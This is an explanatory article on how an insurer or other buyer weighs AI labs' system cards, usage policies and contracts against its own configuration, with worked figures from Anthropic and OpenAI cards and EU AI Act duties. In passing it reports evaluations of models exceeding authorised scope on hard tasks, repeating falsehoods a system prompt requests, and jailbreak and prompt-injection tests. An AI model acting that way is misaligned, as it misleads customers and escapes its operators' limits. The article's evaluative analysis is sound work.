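# How companies that deploy AI models use a lab's safety claims in their own risk decisions

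## What labs publish about a model and what a buying company has to decide

Most companies that use advanced AI models buy access to them from a lab rather than train their own. A lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains models and sells their use. The buyer, or deploying company, may be a bank, hospital or retailer that builds the model into its own product or process. With each new model, the lab publishes safety claims, which are statements that the model does or does not behave in some way under stated test conditions. The buyer then has to decide how much to rely on those claims for its own product, whose instructions, data and users the lab has never seen.

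Suppose an insurer wants a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, to answer its customers' questions and look up their policies. Its first candidate is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The insurer's software would send requests to the model and receive answers through a programming interface (API). The model would run on machines the insurer does not control.

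### The model and the configuration

The insurer chooses much of the rest. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before every customer's message, such as to answer only about the insurer's own products and never promise a payout. It connects the model to the policy database. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory or several steps to finish a task, and a model inside a scaffold is an agent. The insurer may also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, perhaps a few thousand old service conversations, so that it learns the company's style. It may add filters that block certain answers. The model's version, system prompt, tools, scaffold, filters and settings together make up the configuration.

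The lab also runs production safeguards around a live model, including monitoring and classifiers (programs that sort messages into allowed and suspect). These safeguards can change what a customer sees. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a June 2026 launch in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some sensitive topics. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos.

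*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. The lab has tested the model and some systems it built around the model, but the insurer is about to build a different system.

### The documents and their readers

The longest document the insurer will find is the system card, the lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions just before the current ones, has more than 200 pages. About 94 of them cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, cyberattacks, and alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developers intend when nobody is checking). Most of this concerns catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which governments and the public have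 good reason to care about. But a finding on whether a science graduate could make a known weapon with the model's help has no bearing on whether the model will misquote the deductible on a home policy.

Fewer pages deal with subjects close to the insurer's own worries. Harmful requests, mental health and bias take up 18 pages, and prompt injection (text hidden in a web page, file or message that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions) takes up nine. Honesty and invented facts take up five pages of the alignment chapter. Judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the current model keeps the same order, with biological threats and autonomy first and harmful requests and agents later.

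Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, lists the readers of system cards as users, policymakers, civil society researchers, AI safety researchers, journalists, enterprise customers and the lab's own staff. In Samadi's account, enterprise customers read them for assurance, while safety researchers read them to compare evaluation practices. A single document for all these readers can hardly follow the order of any one reader's decision, so the insurer has to rearrange the information itself.

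Model cards were originally much shorter and focused more on the adopter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. It argued that people choosing a model for a particular setting had no way to learn where it failed. Researchers had found that commercial face analysis made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only once the products were in use. A model card would give the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and test results broken down by group and condition. The idea of listing out-of-scope uses came partly from warning labels on food and toys. The paper's list of expected readers includes organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology. Its two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

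A general-purpose language model has too many uses to list briefly, unlike a smile detector, which does one job. The intended-use heading, which mattered most to an adopter, therefore became much less informative. Samadi traces the public-facing system card to Meta, which in 2022 used the name for explanations of whole products, such as Instagram's feed ranking, because a product may contain many models. Labs now use the name for their release reports on frontier models, which have become very long. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reports that the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long.

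The name "system card" can mislead a buyer. The AI Research Center (2026), in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, observes that some organisations use it for a description of an application's architecture, and others for a description of a model family, its evaluations and the reasons for releasing it. Anthropic uses the term in the second sense, and where its cards do describe a complete system, that system is Anthropic's own. In the September card, for example, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An insurer using the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume the same improvement.

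For this purchase, the acceptable use policy is shorter and more useful. It contains the vendor's rules on what buyers may do with the model and which precautions they must take. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists several insurance tasks as high-risk: underwriting or pricing a policy, deciding a claim, deciding whether something is covered, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy. Before a recommendation of this kind reaches a customer as advice or takes effect as a decision, a qualified person with authority to change it must review it, and the insurer must tell the customer that AI produced it. Any public-facing chatbot must also disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

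The high-risk requirements do not apply to general information or to explaining a decision that a qualified person has already made. Where the law permits, an insurer may also pay a claim without prior human review, but this exception does not cover partial or reduced payments. Customers of the insurer's assistant will move from general information toward a coverage decision without noticing. A customer might start with "What does water damage cover usually include?", which is a request for general information, and then ask "My pipe burst last night, am I covered?", which is very close to a request for a coverage decision.

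These rules also change. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the version in force since November 12. In it, Anthropic says it revises the policy every year and describes most of the latest edits as clarification. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, written for German product teams, Cornelißen (2026) argues that clarification also has consequences, because a client or the team's own legal department can hold the team to a rule once it is in the text.

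The lab's safety framework is less directly related to the insurer's product. It is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which shows how it meets California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Risk reports apply the safety framework to all of a lab's models, whereas a system card comes out with each release and covers the new model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covers all of its models as of mid-July. An insurer can learn from these documents how the lab makes decisions, but very little about customer service.

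Security certificates and audit reports, such as ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, are for the buyer's security and procurement staff. They show that an outside auditor has examined how the vendor protects data and controls access to its systems. They do not cover whether the model gives correct answers, so a buyer who treats them as evidence of "AI safety" has confused two different risks.

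Finally, labs publish contract terms, which lawyers write for the customer's lawyers. For business customers, Anthropic maintains commercial terms of service, a data processing addendum, service-specific terms and a policy on supported regions, alongside the usage policy. The contract determines what the lab owes the insurer if the model behaves differently from the test results described in the system card.

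### Who stands between the lab and the buyer

So far the insurer has dealt with Anthropic directly. It could also buy the same model through a cloud company, for example on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Or it could subscribe to contact-centre software with a model built in, without ever setting out to buy a model. The supply chain is longest when the software vendor gets the model through a cloud company, which puts two companies between the insurer and the lab that wrote the system card.

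Suppliers in this chain pass on obligations more reliably than information. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that contain Claude. Nothing comparable ensures that buyers learn how the model is configured, apart from legal disclosure requirements. The software vendor chose the model version, wrote the system prompt and may have fine-tuned the model, and the lab's card doesn't cover that work. The insurer may not know which card to read unless it asks the vendor which model version the product uses.

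### The decision, step by step

A buying company's decision starts with a description of how it will use the model, specific enough for a reviewer to work out which errors are possible. "A customer service assistant" is too vague for this, but "an assistant that answers policyholders in English and Spanish, can read their policy records but not change them, and passes every disputed claim to an employee" is specific enough.

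The insurer then ranks the use by the harm those errors could do. A wrong branch opening time wastes someone's trip. If the assistant wrongly tells a family that their policy covers flood damage, they may sign a repair contract they cannot pay for. Showing one customer's medical details to another does harm that cannot be undone. Anthropic's high-risk list is only a minimum, since the company warns that its requirements do not replace local law and that its products may not suit every use.

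After the ranking, the insurer gathers evidence, using the system card. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest how an adopter can use each part of the card. The section on intended use shows whether the product is in scope. Evaluation results give a first idea of how often the system will fail, and so of where a person should check its work. Known limitations help the buyer choose compensating controls, which are extra protections against weaknesses it cannot remove.

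Next the insurer looks for gaps between that evidence and its own plan. The AI Research Center offers good questions to ask about any claim: what exactly does it describe, which version and configuration did the testers use, what went wrong in the tests, who ran them, and what later change would invalidate the result? Asking these questions about the September card reveals several gaps. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It broke down its own prompt injection results by coding, computer use and web browsing, but the insurer's assistant will read customers' messages and attached documents. Anthropic also has not tested the model on this insurer's policy wordings.

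The insurer can close some gaps with more evidence. For others it sets conditions: an employee reviews every answer about coverage, a filter stops messages that promise payment, and the assistant can open only the record of the customer who has logged in. If the insurer uses only the system prompt to forbid opening other customers' records, it is relying on the model to obey. Having the database block those requests is stronger because it works whether or not the model obeys. A buyer that limits permissions well therefore relies on fewer of the lab's claims.

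Some risk will remain, and a named person with the authority to refuse it should decide whether to accept it. If that person refuses, the insurer could still launch the assistant for general questions only and leave policy lookups for later.

The insurer then has to monitor the product, which can change without any action on its part. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the lab changed Fable 5's live safeguards in August 2026, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The affected questions included everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, so a health insurer running an assistant on Fable 5 could have seen its answers change without touching its own software. Anthropic also released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so a review that takes a quarter may end after a newer model has arrived.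 The lab can revise its documents too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The two products have different safeguards, so a buyer would want to know which one a chart describes and should record the date of the card it relied on.

### Three views of how much to rely on the lab

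The hard part of this procedure is deciding how much of the evidence may come from the lab. Some argue that the insurer can largely trust the lab's evidence and contract, since the lab knows the model far better than any customer can and the contract can assign responsibility for failures. Others argue that the insurer must test the system it will actually run, because behaviour depends on the configuration, which only the insurer has. Still others want an independent check, because the lab wants the sale and the insurer's own project team wants the launch.

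These views rest partly on different answers to three factual questions. The first is whether safety claims still hold after someone modifies the model, especially by fine-tuning it. The second is whether they hold for an unmodified model that receives tools, documents and users the lab did not test. The third is whether an ordinary insurer, without a research staff, can test well enough to find out. If the claims mostly hold, buyers can rely largely on the vendor's evidence, and much private testing only repeats it. If the claims often fail but buyers can detect the failures, buyers should do the testing. The case for an outside examiner is strongest if the claims fail in ways a typical buyer would miss.

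## How to read a system card as a buyer

A buyer needs to know what the lab measured before it can judge whether a safety claim will hold in its own product. The claim is usually a score, most often a percentage. To interpret it, the buyer also needs to know the model version, its configuration, the test set (the requests the testers sent), the grader (the person or program that marked the answers) and the margin of error. If the lab leaves out any of these, the score may still be true, but the buyer has no basis for applying it to its own product.

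OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is very hard or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra also ran without those safeguards, so a buyer can't tell if the test conditions were the same. It also omits the number of attempts, and no failures in 20 attempts would be far weaker evidence than none in 2,000. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It says the test requests came from live use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but it gives no score. OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for more detail, and a buyer should check it before copying either claim into a risk assessment.

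### What each part of a claim contributes

A model's name does not reliably identify its version. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its system cards, lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to the Luna card for an update of October 29. A buyer that recorded only "GPT-6 Luna" will not know which version it reviewed. One card may also cover several models with different ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra "High" for the ability to improve AI systems and places Sol below that level.

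A model's configuration can matter more than its version. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several variants of that model, which shared a checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but had different safeguards. On one set of dangerous biology requests, every variant with full production safeguards refused every request. An early variant with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore true of only some of the variants SecureBio tested in a period of less than three weeks.

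Settings are part of the configuration too. Many current models let the buyer choose the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with a curve across effort levels. Anthropic had to correct its June card for Fable 5 because it had listed the wrong effort level for a benchmark result. Labs sometimes apply results from one setting to another. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on the "pro" setting of its reasoning model, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies". That may well have been right, since the underlying model was the same, but buyers of the pro setting were relying on OpenAI's judgement rather than on a test.

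A failure rate depends on which cases the lab tested. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that represent difficult cases in its live traffic, so the failure rate on them will be higher than the rate across all conversations. The cases also come from OpenAI's users rather than the insurer's. Removing examples from a test also changes the result. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI adapted an academic test of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules) and removed the examples on which all its models had consistently behaved safely. This made the test better at distinguishing models, but its score can't be used to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in general.

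One GPT-5.2 model scored below its predecessor on the same jailbreak test. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. Graders are now often models, because the tests produce more answers than people could read, and a grader's mistake looks the same as a mistake by the model being tested. So a buyer should find out what counted as a failure and whether anyone read a sample of the failures.

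### A worked example from Anthropic

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is good to practise on because Anthropic supplies most of the parts. The insurer is considering the newer Fable 5.2, so it should not copy these figures into its file, but it can use them to learn what to look for in the newer card. Mowshowitz's review shows that the newer card also has a section 4 on safeguards and harmlessness.

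Anthropic ran the tests in section 4 on the final snapshot of the model in two configurations: through the API with no system prompt, and on claude.ai with a near-final version of its system prompt. The main test sends single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It measures the harmless response rate, the share of requests for which the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. Other tests use whole conversations and measure the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

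| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless responses | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Single harmless requests: wrongly refused | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Single self-harm requests: harmless responses | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Self-harm conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child-safety conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% (±6) | 100% |
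| Election conversations: appropriate throughout | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

Scores close to 100% look more alike than they are, so it helps to turn them into failure rates. On single harmful requests, the model failed 5.33% of the time without a system prompt and 0.47% of the time on claude.ai. The first rate is about eleven times the second, or between 8 and 16 times at the extremes of the margins. That is a very large difference for the same model with different instructions.

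These rates apply to harmful requests, which most customers never make. Suppose the insurer's assistant receives a million messages a year and one in a thousand is a harmful request like those in the test. The assistant would give about 53 harmful answers a year at the API rate and about five at the claude.ai rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the insurer would have to estimate its own rate from old service logs.

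Which of two models looks safer can depend on the column a buyer reads. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 failed on 3.66% of the harmful requests, fewer than Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, it failed on 1.46%, about three times as many as Fable 5.1. Both differences are larger than the margins of error. Fable 5.1 seems to depend more on its instructions, so a buyer that writes its own instructions has more to gain or lose with that model.

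Anthropic says most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal substances. Typically, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one scenario it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it grades conservatively to catch a wider range of possible failures, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The 5.33% therefore probably overstates how often the model gave seriously dangerous help. An insurer might still not want its own assistant to give such answers, so it has to decide for itself what counts as a failure.

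The conversation tests are closer to how customers use an assistant than the single-request tests are. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of an imaginary user, with objectives and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. On single self-harm requests without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time, but it handled only 60% of self-harm conversations appropriately throughout. Across the conversation tests, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which helps to explain such drops. A life insurer should look at the 60% figure first, because its customers include people who have just lost a husband or wife.

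A buyer can use the margins to judge which differences deserve attention. The older Mythos 5 scored 54% (±14) on the self-harm conversations, so its successor's 60% is no evidence of improvement. The rise from 60% to 94% with the claude.ai prompt is well outside the margins. The prompt made no detectable difference in the election tests. Each topic has its own grading rubric, so scores of 60% on self-harm and 84% on child safety do not show that the model handles self-harm worse.

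The insurer plans to answer customers in English and Spanish, but the test set does not include Spanish. Its seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language. The harmless response rate may be just as high in Spanish, but these results do not show that.

### Why neither column describes the insurer's product

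Both columns show scores without Anthropic's production safeguards. Anthropic reports that the safeguards helped reduce some of the weaknesses in the conversation tests, but it does not give scores with them on. In this section "Fable 5.1" means the model without safeguards, although elsewhere in the card it means the model with them. A buyer that looks up the product by name will find 94.67% and may think that figure applies to the service on sale.

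The second mismatch is the system prompt, because the insurer writes its own. That prompt might be two pages on tone, opening hours and which policies to recommend, with nothing about customers in distress. Some of the protection on claude.ai comes from specific instructions in its system prompt. For example, before launch Anthropic added wording to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user describes it that way first.

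In the child-safety results, Anthropic writes that "we encourage API developers to apply system prompt safeguards", and in the self-harm results it asks developers to add comparable protections wherever users may be in distress. The insurer would need to do this before launch. It can start from the wording of the claude.ai system prompt, which is public, but nobody has measured how well the borrowed sentences work alongside the insurer's other instructions. They may also lead to more wrong refusals, since the claude.ai configuration refused 0.34% of harmless requests and the bare API refused none.

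The insurer's product may fall outside the range between the two columns. A system prompt can make a model behave worse than it would with no prompt, for instance by telling it to keep every customer in the chat and never refer anyone elsewhere. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to state something it knows to be false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. If the insurer's prompt says that the company settles every claim within five days, the model may repeat this promise to customers even when the records it has been given show otherwise.

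The insurer also has to decide what happens when a Fable 5.2 safeguard flags a question. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications automatically pass flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. API customers must configure this fallback themselves. If the insurer sets it up, some of its customers will get answers from an older model, and the Fable 5.2 system card will not be the right guide to those answers.

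### Comparing cards across models and labs

Anthropic has used the two-column format for some time, including in its July card for Claude Opus 5. There it compared claude.ai with the API without a system prompt, and again found that claude.ai's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. In the Opus 5.5 card of September 22, which is newer than the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It also discloses that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model it evaluated. Labs have a commercial reason to leave out results like these, so their inclusion is some reason to trust the rest of the card.

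Anthropic runs its tests under different conditions. The tests of harmful requests leave out production safeguards. In the September card, the prompt injection tests include the fallback to an older model. On the Fable 5.2 product page, Anthropic gives capability scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. A procurement team that copies a safety score and a capability score into one spreadsheet may be describing two different systems.

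OpenAI organises its cards differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health questions, as well as outside tests by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Two entries should especially interest the insurer. One tests for hallucinations (invented facts) using cases flagged by users. The other, listed under avoiding deceptive interactions with users, involves a broken search tool. An assistant that looks up policies will at some point query a database that does not respond, and the insurer needs to know whether the model will tell the user. The hallucination section is about one page long, while the chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is more than 25.

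A buyer cannot directly compare OpenAI's percentages with Anthropic's, because the two labs used different prompts and grading rules. Scores from two cards by the same lab are not safe to compare either. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about routine updates to its evaluations. A buyer can safely compare only models that appear in the same table.

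Even scores in the same table may not be comparable. On the Fable 5.2 page, Anthropic compares its models with OpenAI's and Google's on a range of benchmarks. In one coding row, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% at "Xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1% at medium effort. According to a footnote, each lab's scores in a cybersecurity row come from its own set of tasks. Anthropic discloses both facts, but a reader who skips the small print will see a ranking that the data do not support.

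Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat described this problem in 2025, noting that Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" for its Copilot products, while Google relies on model cards and separate safety documents. Without a common structure or format, they argued, adopters who try to compare products against their own risk tolerance will end up confused. They also argued that a company managing the risk of a whole system needs more than a card about the model. They argued from practice and did not measure how often buyers make mistakes, but the cards of 2026 support their point about comparison.

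They propose a card for the complete system, in a format that software can read, with a standard identifier for each known safety hazard. The security industry already identifies software flaws with CVE numbers, which let a company check whether a product contains a known flaw and whether the supplier has fixed it. AI models have no equivalent, so a buyer has to compare successive cards by hand to find out whether a weakness like the one in self-harm conversations remains.

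### Open-weight models

If the insurer wants to keep its customers' medical details on its own machines, it could choose an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run. The insurer would then control the whole configuration, but no lab would run classifiers or monitoring on the live service. The insurer would also depend even more on the documentation, which is often less detailed than for models that a lab hosts.

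*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% had an explicit licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The buyer of a model without such a policy gets no equivalent of Anthropic's list of high-risk insurance tasks and has to draw up its own.

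Chae and colleagues got the 75.2% by searching the cards for safety-related keywords. A keyword shows that a developer mentioned a risk, not that it tested for it. They found that safety sections frequently rely on general disclaimers, for example that a model "may generate harmful content". Such disclaimers include no test set, grader or score, and no account of which failures occurred or what kind of pressure made the model less safe. A buyer learns only that something could go wrong, which it could have assumed of any language model. Chae and colleagues did not count the cards with this fault, so "frequently" is their judgement.

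Their figures on popularity are firmer. A model's download count had practically no relation to how much safety and governance information its card contained. Documentation varied by developer, with Meta and Google generally providing more and Alibaba providing less for its Qwen models. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a widely used model has a well-documented safety record.

Chae and colleagues also describe a disclosure gap specific to this market. Developers often train an open-weight model partly on another model's output or feedback, and rarely disclose this in any standard way. A buyer then cannot tell whether the model's refusal behavior came from its own developer or from another model. The insurer could reject one model for how it handles distressed customers, then unknowingly choose another that was trained on the first one's output or feedback.

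### Which claims the insurer can use

The insurer can use some statements in a card at once because they hold however the model is configured. For example, Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026 whatever system prompt it receives. The insurer can also act on reported weaknesses immediately. Its own setup may happen to fix a weakness that Anthropic found on the bare API, but preparing for that weakness takes little effort. Good results need more caution, since a buyer that relies on one may leave out a protection it turns out to need.

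The insurer can use most of the claims that matter to customer service only after running its own tests. To measure bias, for example, Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks questions such as which of two book-club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. Mythos 5.1 got 100% right when the text gave no clue and the correct answer was "unknown", and 89.9% right when the text contained the answer. These are good results, but Anthropic ran the benchmark without a system prompt, and the benchmark does not test whether an assistant explains an exclusion as patiently to a customer of 78 as to one of 22.

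On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Their net scores were almost the same, but the extra wrong answers matter to an insurer because a wrong statement about cover can cost a customer far more than "I don't know, let me connect you to a colleague". The insurer should test the models with questions about its own policies and count wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

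The insurer should spend little of its review on the remaining claims, which concern risks to the public or to the lab itself. The table sorts the claims in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 this way and adds OpenAI's self-improvement rating.

| Use to the insurer | Claim | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly usable | The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | Supply newer facts and current policy terms from its own database |
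| Directly usable | The model more often repeats low-harm falsehoods when a system prompt asks it to | Check every factual statement in its own system prompt |
| Directly usable | Self-harm conversations go badly without a system prompt | Write instructions for customers in distress before launch |
| Usable after a test of its own | Harmless response rate of 94.67% or 99.53% | Send harmful requests to its own configuration, in English and Spanish |
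| Usable after a test of its own | Appropriate response rates in whole conversations | Simulate long conversations with its own kinds of customer |
| Usable after a test of its own | Scores on the bias benchmark | Ask the same policy question as customers of different ages and backgrounds |
| Usable after a test of its own | Accuracy on factual questions | Ask about its own policy wordings and count wrong answers separately |
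| Usable after a test of its own | Resistance to prompt injection | Hide instructions in test messages and attachments |
| Not about the insurer's risk | Ability to help with biological or chemical weapons | Note only that the related safeguards may block harmless health questions |
| Not about the insurer's risk | Rating for AI self-improvement | Leave it out of the product review |
| Not about the insurer's risk | Overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment | Treat it as background on the vendor |

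## The case for relying on the vendor's evidence and contract

An insurer that retested every relevant claim in a system card would spend months repeating the lab's work, and would probably do it less well. People who favour relying on the vendor therefore think the buyer should accept the lab's evidence for ordinary uses, save its own effort for uses that could do serious harm, and rely on contract and law if the lab's statements turn out to be false.

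Customers see only the service on sale, but the lab can also run the model without its production safeguards, compare it with unreleased versions and study difficult conversations from its live traffic. The lab can retrain a model that fails, while a customer can only work around the failure.

The scale of the lab's testing matters most for rare failures. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of single harmful requests, with a margin of 0.08 percentage points. If that is a standard 95% margin and the requests were independent, Anthropic needed roughly 28,000 requests to reach it. An insurer that sent 200 such requests to a model with the same failure rate would have a 39% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the model never fails.

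Many companies also buy the same model, and any of them may discover that a published result is false. A lab that misreports a result therefore risks its reputation with all its customers. This risk deters only false claims that are precise enough to disprove. When OpenAI calls a model "significantly safer" without giving a score, nobody can prove the claim false.

How much a company checks should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An assistant that summarises internal meetings may run on the same model as one that tells families whether their insurance covers a burst pipe, but a mistake in the meeting notes usually wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. For the meeting assistant, reading the system card and the usage policy may be enough.

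A contract can give the buyer firmer assurance than the lab's reputation does. If a lab has to pay for false statements, it has a reason to check them, and the company best placed to find a fault bears the cost of missing it. A buyer can learn much about whether labs' contracts work this way by reading their standard terms.

### What the banking and fintech associations argue

Much of this argument appears in *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies*, a 2026 report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other US trade associations: the Independent Community Bankers of America, the American Fintech Council and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards. Third-party risk management is a company's process for checking, contracting with and monitoring its suppliers. The report drew on a roundtable with banks, technology companies,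 and current and former regulators. JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Anthropic took part, but that did not mean they endorsed the report.

The associations argue that banks once had few enough vendors to examine each one before using it, but now have hundreds or thousands, whose own subcontractors change with little notice. AI models are harder still to review because developers update them continuously and they may behave differently in different contexts. Even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to explain its model as fully as existing reviews require. The associations conclude that banks should put less effort into complete documentation before launch and more into monitoring and "circuit breakers", which let a bank notice a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work.

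The associations' other main concern is bargaining power. They write that nearly all US financial institutions now rely on a few cloud companies and model developers, so a bank cannot credibly threaten to switch, and large vendors can decline to share test results or performance data. The associations ask regulators not to criticise a bank for lacking information it could not obtain commercially. The bank could instead use other sources, add its own controls or accept some remaining risk with its senior managers' knowledge.

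Similarly, they want regulators to confirm that a bank may have to check how its direct vendor manages subcontractors, but need not vet the subcontractors itself. Roundtable participants said that in some cases a bank would face legal obstacles even in asking to see the vendor's contracts with its subcontractors. Under this approach, an insurer that bought contact-centre software built on Anthropic's model would ask the software company how it had assessed the model, rather than send Anthropic its own questionnaire.

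The most practical proposal is a "common app", a standard set of questions for vendors that regulators would accept as the basic check before a purchase. More than 4,000 US banking organisations have to manage third-party risk. If each sent the same lab its own questionnaire, the lab would answer much the same questions thousands of times, and few banks would learn anything new. The associations also support certification, which would let many buyers use one assessment. Banks would still make their own inquiries about matters that vary with the use. Similarly, the insurer would not learn from even a complete common app how well a model reads its policy wordings.

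The associations have an interest in lighter supervision, and their evidence is testimony. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026), the roundtable took place the same month the report came out. The roundtable's rules kept comments anonymous, and the associations do not say how many banks asked a lab for test results or how often labs refused.

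The reliance they recommend depends on an authority that can make vendors cooperate, not on trust alone. They want federal guidance to stay detailed because banks can point to it when a vendor resists, and they propose that banks report uncooperative vendors to regulators.

### How EU law passes information down the chain

The European Union's AI Act gives some of this information a legal basis. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or system and supplies it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. An insurer that built its own assistant on a lab's API for use in the EU would usually be both.

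Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the lab to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts and produces, its licence, what a builder needs to integrate it, and information about its training data. This information is useful to engineers, but the list does not include test results. For the most capable models, the Act also requires the lab to document its evaluation results in a separate file. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this file, but customers have no right to it.

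Article 53 also benefits only the companies that build systems. If the insurer subscribes to finished contact-centre software, the software company receives the Annex XII information, but the insurer has to ask for it.

The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. Under Article 25, the "provider" of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A buyer can become the provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one or changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the insurer began using its service assistant to set life insurance premiums, it would take on all of a provider's duties.

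Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier. Article 26 does not require it to rerun the supplier's tests. Under the Act, deployers are thus expected to rely heavily on documents, provided that the documents fit the use.

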